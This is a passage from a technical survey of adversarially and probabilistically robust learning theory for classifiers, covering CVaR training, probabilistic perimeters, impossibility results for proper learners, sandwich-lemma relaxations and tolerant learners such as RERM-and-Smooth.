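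CVaR is never lower than the quantile, because it averages the losses at or beyond it. It is also convex, so the CVaR of a weighted average of two sets of losses is at most the same weighted average of their CVaRs. Robey and colleagues cite a 2007 result by Nemirovski and Shapiro that no convex upper bound on the quantile is tighter.

A convenient formula for CVaR is

min over α of { α + E[ max(ℓ − α, 0) ] / ρ }.

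Raising the threshold α slightly increases the first term by the same amount and reduces the second by that amount times Pr[ ℓ > α ] / ρ. The two changes cancel when a share ρ of the losses lies above α, so the best threshold is the quantile itself. In the example at ρ = 0.2, the best threshold is 0.4. The losses of 0.5 and 4.0 exceed it by 0.1 and 3.6, so the average excess over all ten perturbations is 0.37. Dividing by 0.2 gives 1.85, and adding the threshold gives 2.25.

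The training algorithm alternates between the threshold and the network. For each training image, it does the following:

1. Draw a batch of random perturbations from U(x) and compute the network's loss on each.
2. Raise α if more than a share ρ of these losses reach it, and lower α if fewer do.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 several times with new perturbations.
4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the average amount by which the losses exceed α. Perturbations with losses below α have no effect on this step.

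Finding the threshold is a convex problem in one variable for any network, whereas adversarial training has to search 3,072 dimensions. If the true CVaR of an example is below ln 2, the network mislabels at most a share ρ of its perturbations, so the example meets the probabilistic standard.

Robey and colleagues also claim that their method needs considerably less computation than adversarial training, since it doesn't use gradients with respect to the image. How much computation it needs depends on how many perturbations the algorithm draws. In *It Begins with a Boundary*, Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023) followed the settings of Robey and colleagues and drew 20 perturbations in each of five rounds, so they ran the network 100 times per image. The seven-step attack that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 runs the network forwards and backwards seven times. Although a backward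 pass takes more computation than a forward one, the seven-step attack still takes less in total.

Replacing the quantile with CVaR also makes the algorithm penalize failures that the relaxed standard was meant to permit. If each error counts as a loss of 1 and s is the failing share, Bungert and colleagues show that CVaR equals s/ρ, up to a maximum of 1. At ρ = 0.01, the input with 3 failures in 1,000 has a probabilistic loss of 0 but a CVaR of 0.3.

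When ρ is small, a small batch of perturbations gives a poor estimate of the CVaR. At ρ = 0.01, a single loss above α in a batch of 20 is already 5 percent of the batch, so the threshold that minimizes the formula is the largest of the 20 losses, and the estimated CVaR equals that loss. New draws would correct this error in the long run, but five rounds of 20 include on average only one perturbation from the worst 1 percent. Bungert and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithms have trouble when the tolerance is very small.

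### Misclassified inputs with zero loss

Bungert and colleagues' main objection to the original formulation is that it can ignore an error on the unaltered input. When points are drawn uniformly from a ball around x, the label that h gives to x itself has no effect on the share of draws that fail. Suppose h mislabels x and a very small region around it, but labels almost everything else in U(x) correctly. The probabilistic loss is then 0, although the classifier is wrong on the input it was most likely to receive. If there are only finitely many possible inputs, a classifier can get every one wrong and still have a probabilistic error of 0 at any positive ρ.

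They repair the definition by also counting an example as a failure if h mislabels x itself. For training, they take the larger of the ordinary loss on x and the CVaR of its perturbations. Using s(x, y) for the failing share again, we can split the repaired error into two parts:

Pr[ h(x) ≠ y ] + Pr[ h(x) = y and s(x, y) > ρ ].

The first part is the standard error. The second part covers inputs that h labels correctly but that lie so close to a decision boundary that more than a share ρ of their perturbations fail. Bungert and colleagues call this second part a probabilistic perimeter, because it measures the size of the boundary while accounting for how the data are distributed. Worst-case error splits the same way, except that its second part includes every correctly labelled input with at least one failing perturbation.

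The name has a geometric justification. For a smooth boundary and a small r, the inputs in the second part form a thin strip along the boundary. Bungert and colleagues prove that as r shrinks, the probability of landing in the strip, divided by r, approaches a constant times the boundary's length (or area, in more than two dimensions), with more weight on stretches where the data are dense. When r is small, both standards therefore amount to ordinary training plus a penalty on boundaries that run through dense regions, but they differ in the size of the penalty.

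That size depends on the width of the strip. If U(x) is a Euclidean ball of radius r and ρ = 0, the strip extends a distance r from the boundary. At ρ = 0.01, it extends only to the point where 1 percent of the ball lies on the wrong side of the boundary. In 3,072 dimensions that distance is about 0.04r, so the penalty is about 4 percent of its worst-case size. At ρ = 0.5 or above the penalty is zero, because a flat boundary can't put more than half of the ball around a correctly labelled input on the wrong side.

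Using CVaR in the perimeter avoids this problem at large ρ. It also lets Bungert and colleagues prove that an optimal classifier exists among all measurable classifiers. With the strict cut-off at ρ, they can prove this only for classifiers that output a number between 0 and 1 instead of a definite label. The difficulty arises when two inputs with different labels have overlapping perturbation sets. A classifier can divide the overlap into alternating stripes so that each input has few enough failures, and it can make the stripes finer and finer without increasing the loss. The limit is a value of one half throughout the overlap, which isn't a definite label.

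Bungert and colleagues show that, when perturbations are uniform on a ball, the lowest achievable error under the CVaR version converges to the lowest worst-case error as ρ approaches 0, but the best classifiers may not converge to a best worst-case classifier. In their counterexample, with numbers filled in, r = 1 and the inputs are at 0, 0.9 and 2.5 on a line. The first two have label 0 and probabilities of 2/5 and 1/5, and the third has label 1 and a probability of 2/5.

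The perturbation sets of the inputs at 0.9 and 2.5 overlap, so no classifier can be fully robust on both. The lowest worst-case error is 1/5, which a classifier achieves by accepting an error on the input at 0.9. Another classifier gives label 1 to everything within distance 1 of 2.5, and also to the single point 0.9. In the limit as ρ approaches 0, its error is also 1/5, because a random perturbation of the input at 0 has zero probability of landing exactly on 0.9. But an attacker can move the input from 0 to 0.9, so its worst-case error is 3/5. Bungert and colleagues prove that this gap can't occur if the distribution of perturbations also gives positive probability to any such isolated data points within the ball.

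The original and repaired versions also differ when ρ is large. At ρ = 1, the original CVaR loss becomes the average-case error, which still depends on the perturbations and not on x itself. Raising ρ above 1, where it is only a mathematical parameter, shrinks the original loss to 0, whereas the repaired loss approaches the standard error. Bungert and colleagues conclude that only the repaired version covers the whole range from ordinary to adversarial training.

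The repair made little difference to real networks. Bungert and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with both versions at four values of ρ, and accuracy on unaltered images differed between the versions by at most about one percentage point. They then tested 100 random perturbations of each image that the networks trained at ρ = 0.01 had mislabelled. The networks mislabelled all 100 perturbations for most of these images, but labelled most of the perturbations correctly for a few. The repair should prevent this second outcome, yet it was not clearly rarer in the repaired version. Bungert and colleagues attribute this to estimating CVaR from a small sample.

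Their results also cast doubt on how well ρ can be interpreted as a training parameter. With the original algorithm, a network trained at ρ = 0.01 met the probabilistic standard at that tolerance on 70.0 percent of test images, while a network trained at ρ = 0.5 met the same 0.01 standard on 81.6 percent. This is partly because the first network labelled only 81.7 percent of unaltered images correctly, compared with 90.7 percent for the second. Even the ordinarily trained network that Robey and colleagues tested reached 79.2 percent at ρ = 0.01. Robey and colleagues chose the training value of ρ by cross-validation, as they did for q and t in the competing methods.

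## Why a single classifier can fail to learn either standard

ERM works in ordinary learning because of uniform convergence. Given enough training examples, each classifier's error on the training data is close to its error on the whole population, so the classifier with the lowest training error has nearly the lowest population error. A finite VC dimension guarantees uniform convergence. Before 2019, every guarantee for robust learning that Montasser and colleagues knew of applied uniform convergence to worst-case error, and so justified RERM.

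Experiments had already given some reason to doubt uniform convergence for robust error, which could be much higher on new data than on the training data even when ordinary error was similar on both. Montasser and colleagues proved that uniform convergence can fail completely. They constructed a class with a VC dimension of 1, the same as thresholds on a line. No proper learner, including RERM, can robustly learn this class from any fixed number of examples, even in the realizable setting.

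### Classifiers with private failure points

The construction is easiest to see on a line. Suppose each input can move by up to r = 1, and two inputs, 0 and 10, both have label 1. We call these inputs the centres. Their perturbation sets, [−1, 1] and [9, 11], don't overlap.

The class contains four classifiers, one for each two-bit string. Each classifier labels every number 1 except its own failure points, which it labels 0. It has a failure point near 0 if the first bit is 1, and one near 10 if the second bit is 1.

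| Classifier | Numbers with label 0 | Worst-case loss at 0 | Worst-case loss at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h00 | none | 0 | 0 |
| h10 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| h01 | 10.2 | 0 | 1 |
| h11 | 0.4 and 10.4 | 1 | 1 |

The class can't shatter any two points, so its VC dimension is 1. To shatter two points, it would need one classifier that gives label 0 to both and another that gives label 0 only to the first. But no two classifiers share a failure point, so at most one classifier gives label 0 to any particular point.

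The last two columns of the table contain all four combinations of 0 and 1, so the worst-case losses shatter the two centres even though the classifiers can't shatter any two points. With k centres, the class has 2^k classifiers, and each centre needs 2^(k−1) private failure points around it. An interval has room for any number of such points. The losses then have VC dimension k, although the class itself still has VC dimension 1.

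RERM is guaranteed to work if the losses have a finite VC dimension, and it needs a number of examples proportional to that dimension. The construction shows that the VC dimension of the class does not bound that of the losses.

The worst-case losses can also have the same VC dimension as the classifiers. For thresholds on a line, the worst-case loss on any example switches between 0 and 1 only once as the threshold t increases. Two examples can therefore produce at most three of the four combinations of losses, so the losses have a VC dimension of 1, as the thresholds do.

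### How the class defeats a proper learner

A learner is given the class and the perturbation sets, so it can compute where each classifier fails, but it isn't told which centres occur in the population. This wouldn't matter if it could output h00, which doesn't fail at any centre.

Montasser and colleagues therefore remove h00 and most of the other classifiers. To defeat a learner with m training examples, they start with 3m centres and keep only the classifiers that fail at exactly m of them. The population is uniform over 2m of the centres, all with label 1. The classifier that fails only at the other m centres has zero worst-case error, so the problem is realizable.

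The smallest case is m = 1, with three centres A, B and C and three classifiers that each fail at a different one. Suppose the single training example is A. The learner can rule out the classifier that fails at A, but it can't determine whether the other centre in the population is B or C. If it is B, the learner should choose the classifier that fails at C, and vice versa. A wrong guess gives a worst-case error of 1/2. If both populations are equally likely, the average error is 1/4.

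The same average holds for larger m. Suppose an adversary chooses the population's 2m centres at random. The learner sees at most m of them, and each centre it hasn't seen is in the population with probability at least 1/2. Its classifier must fail at m centres. Even if all of these are unseen, on average at least m/2 of them are in the population, which is a quarter of the population's centres.

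For any learner, then, at least one population produces an average error of 1/4 or more. Let q be the probability that the error on this population exceeds 1/8. The average error is at most q + (1 − q)/8, which reaches 1/4 only if q is at least 1/7. The learner therefore doesn't meet the PAC requirement when ε ≤ 1/8 and δ < 1/7.

RERM can't avoid the problem by looking for robust errors on the training data. If ten examples reveal ten different centres out of 30, 184,756 classifiers have no robust errors on those examples, but only one of them has no robust errors on the whole population.

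The learner fails only because it has to output a classifier from the class. Each point gets label 0 from at most one classifier, so a majority vote of any three would label every point 1 and have zero worst-case error on all these populations.

### One class for every sample size

So far the class depends on m, and a learner with many more than m examples could succeed. Montasser and colleagues therefore combine the constructions for all values of m into a single class. Each m gets its own block of 3m centres, and none of the perturbation sets overlap. The classifiers from one block label every centre in the other blocks 0, so they are no use in those blocks.

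The combined class still can't shatter two points. For example, two centres in the same block always get the same label as each other, and two centres in different blocks never both get label 1. The other cases are similar.

A learner could still succeed on any one of these populations if it kept collecting examples. For m = 500, it would see all 1,000 centres after about 7,500 draws on average, and could then choose a classifier that is robust at every one. But the number of examples required grows without limit as m increases, and PAC learning requires a single number that is enough for every distribution. No such number exists for a proper learner. The agnostic setting includes all these populations, so proper learning is impossible there too.

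Worst-case robustness doesn't always need more data than ordinary learning. Montasser and colleagues give an extreme example in which the class contains every classifier on an infinite set of inputs, and any input can be perturbed into any other. The VC dimension is infinite, so ordinary learning is impossible. But only a classifier that gives every input the same label can be robust, and in the realizable setting one example is enough to determine that label.

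### What a fixed tolerance can save

The 2019 construction doesn't work under the probabilistic standard with uniform perturbations, because isolated failure points don't add to the share of perturbations that cause failure. Robey and colleagues replace each private failure point with a small region and use the resulting class to compare the two standards.

Their proposition assumes that the distribution of perturbations has a density and covers the whole perturbation set. For every ρ₀ between 0 and 1/2, it states that there is a class for which the number of training examples required is:

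- of order log₂(1/ρ₀) at ρ = 0
- of constant order for any ρ from ρ₀ to 1 − ρ₀

In the formal version in the appendix, both quantities are divided by ε², and ordinary learning has the same constant order as the relaxed standard. The proposition is only that such a class exists. Robey and colleagues omit this qualification in their introduction, where they claim that probabilistically robust learning has the same sample complexity as ERM.

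The number of centres, k, is log₂(1/ρ₀) rounded up, plus 1. Each private region takes up at most ρ₀/k of a perturbation set. At ρ = 0, any private region counts as a failure, so the losses shatter all k centres. At ρ = ρ₀, the regions no longer count as failures, because even if an input's perturbation set overlaps k regions of the same classifier, the classifier fails on at most a share ρ₀ of that set.

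The reduction in sample size is modest unless ρ₀ is extremely small. The class has 8 centres at ρ₀ = 0.01 and 21 at ρ₀ = 10⁻⁶. The ratio between the two sample sizes is only logarithmic in 1/ρ₀, although Robey and colleagues call the reduction exponential.

The proposition's definition of sample complexity is also a problem. It is the number of examples needed for the lowest error on the training data to come within ε of the lowest error in the population, whereas the PAC definition uses the number of examples the best learner needs. The difference matters here because the class includes a classifier that gives label 1 to everything.

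When perturbations are uniform, no other classifier in the class does better than the constant classifier on any example at ρ = 0. The constant classifier has a loss of 0 on every example with label 1. On an example with label 0, every classifier in the class has a loss of 1, because each gives label 1 to nearly all the perturbations. A learner could therefore output the constant classifier without looking at any data and always achieve the lowest error in the class.

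The logarithmic factor doesn't hold even for the quantity in the proposition. The constant classifier always has the lowest training error, which equals the share of training examples with label 0. Estimating that share to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² examples, whatever the value of ρ₀. The proof takes the factor from a general bound based on the VC dimension of the losses. The factor is correct for uniform convergence, which requires the training errors of all the classifiers to be accurate at once.

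The 2019 argument can repair the result for proper learners. Suppose we keep only the classifiers that fail at exactly a third of the k centres, which removes the constant classifier. At ρ = 0, a proper learner then needs more than k/3 examples to get its error reliably below 1/8. At ρ₀, all the remaining classifiers are equally good, so the learner needs no examples.

This reduces the number of examples needed, but only slightly at any practical tolerance. With ρ₀ at one in a million, the argument shows only that seven examples are not enough at ρ = 0. To show that 1,000 are not enough, the construction would need 3,000 centres and a ρ₀ of about 10^−903. The regions must be this small because each extra centre doubles the number of regions that must fit into the same perturbation set.

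### A hard class for every tolerance

Robey and colleagues' class becomes easy to learn once ρ reaches ρ₀, so it left open whether a positive tolerance always makes proper learning possible. Raman, Subedi and Tewari proved in *Probabilistically Robust PAC Learning* (2022) that it doesn't. For every ρ in [0, 1), there is a class with VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn under the probabilistic error at level ρ. The proof uses ordinary balls of radius r and uniform perturbations, so the result doesn't depend on an unusual choice of either.

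Raman and colleagues enlarge the failure regions until they use up the whole tolerance. Around each centre, every classifier in the class gives label 0 to a shared region that fills exactly a fraction ρ of the ball. Each classifier also has its own private regions, as before. A private region can now be as small as we like, because any failure beyond the shared region puts the classifier over the tolerance.

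Suppose ρ = 0.01 and there are two centres, with private regions that each take up 0.001 of a ball:

| Classifier | Failing share, first centre | Failing share, second centre | Loss, first centre | Loss, second centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h00 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0 | 0 |
| h10 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 1 | 0 |
| h01 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0 | 1 |
| h11 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 1 | 1 |

The losses are the same as in the worst-case example, so they again shatter the two centres. The shared regions don't increase the VC dimension, because all the classifiers agree on every point in them.

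The rest of the argument is almost unchanged. With 3m centres and only the classifiers that fail at m of them, any proper learner with m examples has a probabilistic error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7 on some population. The step that combines the blocks for different values of m must change, because mislabelling a centre in another block no longer counts as a failure. The classifiers from other blocks must instead mislabel a small reserved region around each centre.

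The theorem holds even for very weak standards of robustness. At ρ = 0.99, a classifier counts as robust on an input if it gets just 1 percent of the perturbations right, yet some class with VC dimension 1 can't be properly learned.

For any one class of this kind, though, the difficulty arises only in a narrow range of tolerances. If we raise ρ to 0.011 in the example, all four classifiers meet the standard at both centres. If we lower it to 0.009, none of them meets it at either. In both cases, the learner's choice of classifier makes no difference at the centres.

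Learning fails here because the cut-off at ρ turns a difference of 0.001 in the failing share into a difference of 1 in the loss. The average-case errors of the four classifiers differ by at most 0.001 on any population made up of the two centres, so any of the four would be good enough by that measure. Raman and colleagues prove that ordinary training is enough for losses that change gradually with the failing share, and also for the probabilistic loss if the learner only has to match the best classifier at a stricter tolerance.

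### How much data digital images could need

Both impossibility theorems require infinitely many perturbations, but a digital image has only finitely many. If each of the 3,072 colour values in a small image can move by up to 8 steps in either direction, each has 17 options, so there are 17^3,072 perturbations.

Raman and colleagues show that proper learning is always possible when the number of perturbations, K, is finite. For a class of VC dimension d, on the order of d·ln K/ε² examples are enough at every tolerance. They prove this by counting labellings. A set of n examples has at most nK perturbations in total, and the class can label that many points in at most about (nK)^d ways. The labels determine the losses, and shattering n examples requires 2^n combinations of losses, so n can't be much larger than d·log₂ K.

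When ρ = 0 and all K perturbations are equally likely, this bound also applies to worst-case robustness. It settles a question from 2019 about whether a proper learner could do as well as an improper one. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour had shown that RERM could succeed with a number of examples that grew as K·log K, and Montasser and colleagues had reduced this to roughly log K with an improper learner.

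The paper notes that a proper learner sometimes needs at least a factor of log K, and its construction gives an estimate of how large that factor could be for images. To defeat a learner with m examples, each centre needs a private failure point for every classifier that fails there. There is one such classifier for each way to choose the other m − 1 failing centres from the remaining 3m − 1, which gives 165 classifiers for m = 4 and 1,001 for m = 5. With 1,000 perturbations per input, the construction therefore defeats learners with up to four examples.

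If each small colour image has 17^3,072 possible perturbations, then for some class of VC dimension 1, no proper learner can reliably get its worst-case error below 1/8 from about 4,500 examples. Ordinary learning of the same class to that accuracy takes on the order of eight examples, ignoring constants.

Allowing rare failures hardly changes this figure. At ρ = 0.01, the shared region uses 1 percent of the perturbations and leaves 99 percent for private failures, each of which can be a single perturbation. Each additional training example multiplies the number of private failures needed by about 6.75, so losing 1 percent of the perturbations lowers the limit by at most one example. Even ρ = 0.99 lowers it by only two or three.

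If we know only a class's VC dimension, a tolerance for rare failures barely reduces the amount of data a proper learner might need. The tolerance can reduce the data needed for a particular class, such as one in which every classifier's failures fit within it, but we can't tell from the VC dimension whether a class is like that.

These results also don't show that neural networks need so much data. Montasser and colleagues left open whether the class of networks with a specific architecture, perhaps with limits on the weights, has a gap between proper and improper learning. The pockets of adversarial examples that Szegedy and colleagues described resemble private failure regions, but the proof also requires that no classifier in the class is robust at all the centres at once. This is less plausible for larger networks. A wide network can represent a vote of several narrow ones, so a learner's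 output that is improper for a narrow architecture may be proper for a wider one.

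## Relaxations under which ordinary training is enough

The classes on which proper learners fail contain classifiers that differ only in tiny regions, but these differences switch the loss between 0 and 1. Relaxing the loss, or the comparison with the best classifier in the class, can keep these differences from making the learner fail. A learner can then succeed by choosing the classifier in the class that minimizes an error on the training data, as ERM does in ordinary learning.

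### A loss without a jump

Raman and colleagues consider losses that are L-Lipschitz in the failing share s, meaning that a change in s changes the loss by at most L times as much. The average-case loss is s itself, so L = 1. The loss min(s/ρ, 1) rises linearly from 0 at s = 0 to 1 at s = ρ and then stays at 1, so L = 1/ρ.

For any such loss, a learner that picks the classifier with the lowest average training loss can learn a class of VC dimension d from about dL²/ε² examples, up to a logarithmic factor. The result holds for any perturbation sets and any distribution on them. It covers min(s/ρ, 1), which is the CVaR objective of Robey and colleagues when each error counts as a loss of 1, but it does not cover the probabilistic loss that CVaR replaces.

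The proof uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of classifiers can fit random noise. Each training example gets a random sign, +1 or −1. A classifier's score is the average of its losses on the examples, each multiplied by that example's sign. The Rademacher complexity is the expected value of the highest score in the class. If it is close to zero, uniform convergence holds.

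The bound then takes three steps:

1. Applying an L-Lipschitz function to the failing shares multiplies their complexity by at most L.
2. The failing share is an average over perturbations. A classifier chosen to fit the signs on average can't do better than classifiers chosen separately for each perturbation. The complexity of the failing shares is therefore at most the average complexity when a single perturbation, such as a fixed shift, alters all the examples.
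3. Once the perturbation is fixed, the altered examples are just m points. On any m points, a class of VC dimension d has a complexity of at most about √(d·ln(m/d)/m).

The total is L·√(d·ln(m/d)/m), which falls to ε when m is about dL²/ε², ignoring the logarithm. It does not depend on the number of perturbations, which can therefore be infinite.

The second step fails for the worst-case loss, which takes a maximum over perturbations instead of an average. The probabilistic loss jumps at ρ, so it isn't Lipschitz for any finite L and the first step fails. In the earlier example with ρ = 0.01, failing shares of 0.010 and 0.011 gave losses of 0 and 1. A Lipschitz loss could differ by that much only if L were at least 1,000, which would multiply the bound by a million. Since the private failure regions can be arbitrarily small, no single value of L is large enough for every class.

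Averaging over perturbations can even make a class with infinite VC dimension learnable. Raman and colleagues show this for the earlier classifiers that output the sign of sin(ωx). Suppose a perturbation multiplies x by a random number drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. If ω and x aren't zero, both labels are equally likely, so the classifier fails on half the perturbations whatever the value of ω. The class is easy to learn only because nearly all its classifiers have this same failure rate.

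### Comparing with a stricter standard

An engineer may still want a sharp cut-off at ρ, because "at most 1 percent of perturbations fail" has a clear meaning. Raman and colleagues show that the learner can keep this cut-off if it only has to match the best classifier under a stricter loss.

Their main tool is a lemma about three losses. For every classifier and every example, suppose that

lower loss ≤ middle loss ≤ upper loss ≤ 1.

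The learner minimizes the upper loss on the training data, and we judge its output by the lower loss. The "sandwich" lemma states that if uniform convergence holds for the middle loss, the output's average lower loss is at most ε above the smallest average upper loss in the class. Let h be the output and h* the classifier with the smallest average upper loss on the population. Then:

- The population average of h's lower loss is at most that of its middle loss.
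- By uniform convergence, that is at most h's middle loss on the training data plus ε/2, and so at most its upper loss on the training data plus ε/2.
- The learner chose h to minimize the upper loss on the training data, so h* does no better there.
- Since h* is a single fixed classifier, its upper loss on the training data is within ε/2 of its population average.

Nobody has to compute the middle loss. It only has to exist.

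The lemma applies with the probabilistic loss at level ρ as the lower loss and the same loss at a stricter level ρ* as the upper loss. The middle loss is a ramp that stays at 0 until the failing share reaches ρ*, then rises linearly to 1 at ρ. Its slope is 1/(ρ − ρ*), so the result for Lipschitz losses gives uniform convergence after about d/((ρ − ρ*)²ε²) examples, ignoring a logarithmic factor. A learner that minimizes the number of training examples with failing shares above ρ* therefore has a probabilistic error at level ρ within ε of the lowest error in the class at level ρ*.

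This doesn't contradict the theorem that there is a class on which every proper learner fails at level ρ. At any stricter level, every classifier in that class violates the standard at every centre, so the lowest error in the class is 1 and any output is good enough. The comparison is useful only if some classifier in the class meets the stricter standard on most inputs.

At ρ* = 0, the upper loss can be the worst-case loss, so the learner is RERM. Raman and colleagues prove that after about d/(ρ²ε²) examples, RERM's probabilistic error at level ρ is within ε of the lowest worst-case error in the class. This guarantee is substantial because RERM can fail the worst-case standard however much data it has. The guarantee is also useful to an engineer who doesn't know the distribution of perturbations, since RERM never uses that distribution.

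However, the distribution must not depend on the training data. The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who sees the trained classifier and puts all the probability on one perturbation that causes an error. The guarantee can also be weak because it compares the learner's probabilistic error with the lowest worst-case error in the class. If that worst-case error is 30 percent, the theorem allows a probabilistic error of just over 30 percent, even if another classifier in the class has a probabilistic error of 5 percent.

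### What halving ρ costs

Halving ρ quadruples 1/ρ², and the logarithm adds a little more. With d = 10 and ε = 0.01, ordinary agnostic learning needs on the order of 100,000 examples. The second column of the table gives the corresponding bound for RERM, including its logarithm but ignoring constants and the δ term.

| ρ | Bound with 1/ρ² | Bound with ln(d/ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 69 million | 460,000 |
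| 0.05 | 304 million | 530,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 billion | 690,000 |
| 0.005 | 40 billion | 760,000 |

The last column comes from a better middle loss, which uses a technique from *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025). Each input is given a finite set of perturbations, called a net, such that every classifier in the class with a failing share above ρ gets at least one of them wrong. A net needs only about d/ρ points, up to a logarithmic factor. The middle loss is 1 if the classifier mislabels any point in the net, and 0 otherwise. This loss is at least the probabilistic loss and at most the worst-case loss, as the sandwich lemma requires.

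With K perturbations per input, uniform convergence takes about d·ln K/ε² examples (see the previous section). Setting K to d/ρ gives d·ln(d/ρ)/ε². Halving ρ then adds about 69,000 examples instead of more than quadrupling the number. This improvement comes from a different proof for the same learner, RERM.

A similar argument improves the bound when ρ* is above 0. About d/(ρ − ρ*)² random perturbations of each input are enough to estimate the share on which each classifier fails to within (ρ − ρ*)/2, so the factor of 1/(ρ − ρ*)² also shrinks to a logarithm. For losses between 0 and 1, the factor of L² shrinks to a logarithm as well.

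The number of examples a proper learner needs must still grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/ρ. The construction from the previous section still works if each private failure region takes up slightly more than a fraction ρ of the perturbation set. At ρ = 0.005, there is room for the 165 regions that make a proper learner fail with four examples. Each further example requires about 6.75 times as many regions, which fit only if ρ shrinks by about the same factor.

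### Conceding some radius

Another relaxation keeps the worst-case loss but compares the learner with the best classifier at a larger radius. A tolerant robust learner's worst-case error at radius r must be within ε of the lowest worst-case error in the class at radius (1 + γ)r, where γ is the tolerance. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2023) introduced this problem for general metric spaces in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*. They argue that nobody knows exactly which perturbations should leave a label unchanged, so it makes little sense to require a learner to match the best classifier at one precise radius.

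This relaxation can still weaken the guarantee substantially. Take the numbers 1 and 2 with label 0, and 5 and 6 with label 1, all equally likely. At r = 1.4, the threshold 3.5 classifies every perturbation correctly. With a tolerance of γ = 0.1, the learner is compared with the best threshold at radius 1.1 × 1.4 = 1.54. At that radius, 2 can reach 3.54 and 5 can reach 3.46, so every threshold fails on at least one of the four numbers. A tolerant learner may therefore have a worst-case error of 25 percent at r = 1.4, although a perfect threshold exists at that radius.

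In return, tolerance allows much simpler learners. The first one that Ashtiani and colleagues analysed in 2023 follows a common practice:

1. Perturb each training example at random.
2. Run an ordinary learner, such as ERM, on the perturbed examples.
3. Label each test input by a majority vote of the labels that the resulting classifier gives to nearby points.

This procedure can fail without tolerance, but with tolerance, and in the realizable setting at the larger radius, it needs a number of examples proportional to d. The bound also contains a factor of (1 + 1/γ) raised to a power proportional to the input dimension p. Even if that power were p, the factor for a small colour image with p = 3,072 and γ = 0.1 would be 11^3,072, or about 10^3,199. Ashtiani and colleagues' second learner replaces this factor with p·log(1 + 1/γ) and also works in the agnostic setting, but it relies on a complicated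 scheme for representing a classifier by a small selection of training examples.

**Regular classes.** Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance*, found a tolerant learner that is simple and proper, but it requires the class to be regular. A class is regular if there is some radius α such that, for every classifier in the class, each point lies in a ball of radius α whose points all get the same label. This excludes isolated failure points. Halfspaces are regular, as are classes whose decision boundaries are all smooth enough.

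Their learner enlarges the perturbation sets by a random amount, up to the full tolerance, and then runs RERM. If the sets are balls of radius r, it needs about d·p·log(p/(γεδ))/ε² examples. The proof assumes that α is at least the distance added to the radius, and replaces each enlarged perturbation set with a finite grid of points. If a regular classifier fails anywhere in a slightly smaller set, it must get a whole ball of points wrong, including a grid point.

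The random enlargement avoids radii at which the lowest training error in the class rises sharply. There are few such radii because the error can rise by at most 1 in total. The sandwich lemma makes the random choice of radius unnecessary. With the grid as the middle loss, RERM works at the full radius (1 + γ)r. Raman and colleagues prove a result of this kind under a similar condition.

The learner also works for perturbation sets that aren't balls. Without tolerance, there are contrived sets for which every proper learner fails, even on halfspaces whose boundaries pass within a fixed distance of the origin. But the tolerant learner must be able to minimize worst-case error exactly over the perturbation sets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that if it can only draw random points from them, the number of draws may have to grow exponentially with p.

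**The almost proper learner.** Ashtiani and colleagues removed the regularity condition in 2025 with a learner called RERM-and-Smooth. It runs RERM at radius (1 + γ)r, then labels each test input by the majority label within distance γr of it. The resulting classifier may not belong to the class, but it is a smoothed version of a single member, so they call it "almost proper".

The vote works because it ignores tiny failure regions. If the smoothed classifier mislabels some point z within distance r of x, the original classifier must mislabel at least half of the ball of radius γr around z. That ball lies inside the ball of radius (1 + γ)r around x and takes up a fraction (γ/(1 + γ))^p of it. The smoothed classifier therefore fails the worst-case standard at radius r only if the original classifier mislabels at least half that fraction of the larger ball.

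This reduces tolerant learning to the probabilistic problem with an extremely small ρ. For the small colour image at γ = 0.1, ρ is about half of 11^−3,072. A bound proportional to 1/ρ² would require an impractical number of examples, but the bound for RERM-and-Smooth grows with ln(1/ρ), which is only about 7,400. In the realizable setting, the algorithm needs about d·(log d + p·log(1 + 1/γ))/ε examples. With d = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is about 7.4 million for this image, compared with 1,000 for ordinary learning.

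For the agnostic setting, Ashtiani and colleagues change the algorithm so that RERM counts errors only on a net of perturbations, which the learner has to construct. The sandwich lemma shows that the original algorithm also works. The lower loss is the smoothed classifier's worst-case loss at radius r, the upper loss is the original classifier's worst-case loss at (1 + γ)r, and the middle loss is its loss on the net. The bound differs only in having a factor of 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

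They also propose a version that covers the input space with a grid, runs RERM on the grid points near each training example, and gives each test input the label of its nearest grid point. They call its sample complexity slightly better because the log d term disappears, but the grid introduces a p·log p term, which is larger unless d exceeds p^p.

RERM-and-Smooth can't become fully proper without a further assumption, because the larger radius can leave every loss unchanged. This happens in the earlier class with private failure points on a line. With r = 1 and centres far enough apart, a failure point at distance 0.2 from a centre lies within both r and (1 + γ)r. Ashtiani and colleagues use a stronger construction in which each classifier fails at a sequence of points converging to the centre, so even testing at a much smaller radius wouldn't help. They assign each classifier a prime q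 and put its failure points at distances r/q, r/q², r/q³ and so on. Powers of different primes never coincide, so no two classifiers share a failure point, and the VC dimension is 1.

When unlabelled examples are plentiful, a robust learner may need far fewer labels. Attias, Hanneke and Mansour proved this in 2022 without tolerance, but their learner relies on complicated subroutines. With tolerance, Ashtiani and colleagues get comparable bounds from a simpler learner, though their bound on the number of labels has an extra factor of log d. In the realizable setting, their learner first uses the unlabelled examples to find a finite list of candidate classifiers, one for each labelling that some classifier fits robustly. It then uses the labelled examples to choose from the list. The number of labels it needs depends mainly on the size of the largest set of points that the class can shatter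 while labelling each point's whole perturbation set consistently. This size can be much smaller than d. The procedure is still impractical because it tries every possible labelling of the unlabelled examples.

The 2026 voting learners need neither tolerance nor a factor of p, so the main remaining advantage of RERM-and-Smooth is that it trains only one classifier.

### When the attacker chooses a distribution

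In many systems, an attacker has some control over a perturbation but can't choose it exactly. Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, model this by making U(x) a set of probability distributions instead of a set of points. The attacker picks a distribution u from the set, and chance picks the perturbation. The error of a classifier h is

E[ max over u in U(x) of Pr( h(z) ≠ y ) ], where z is drawn from u.

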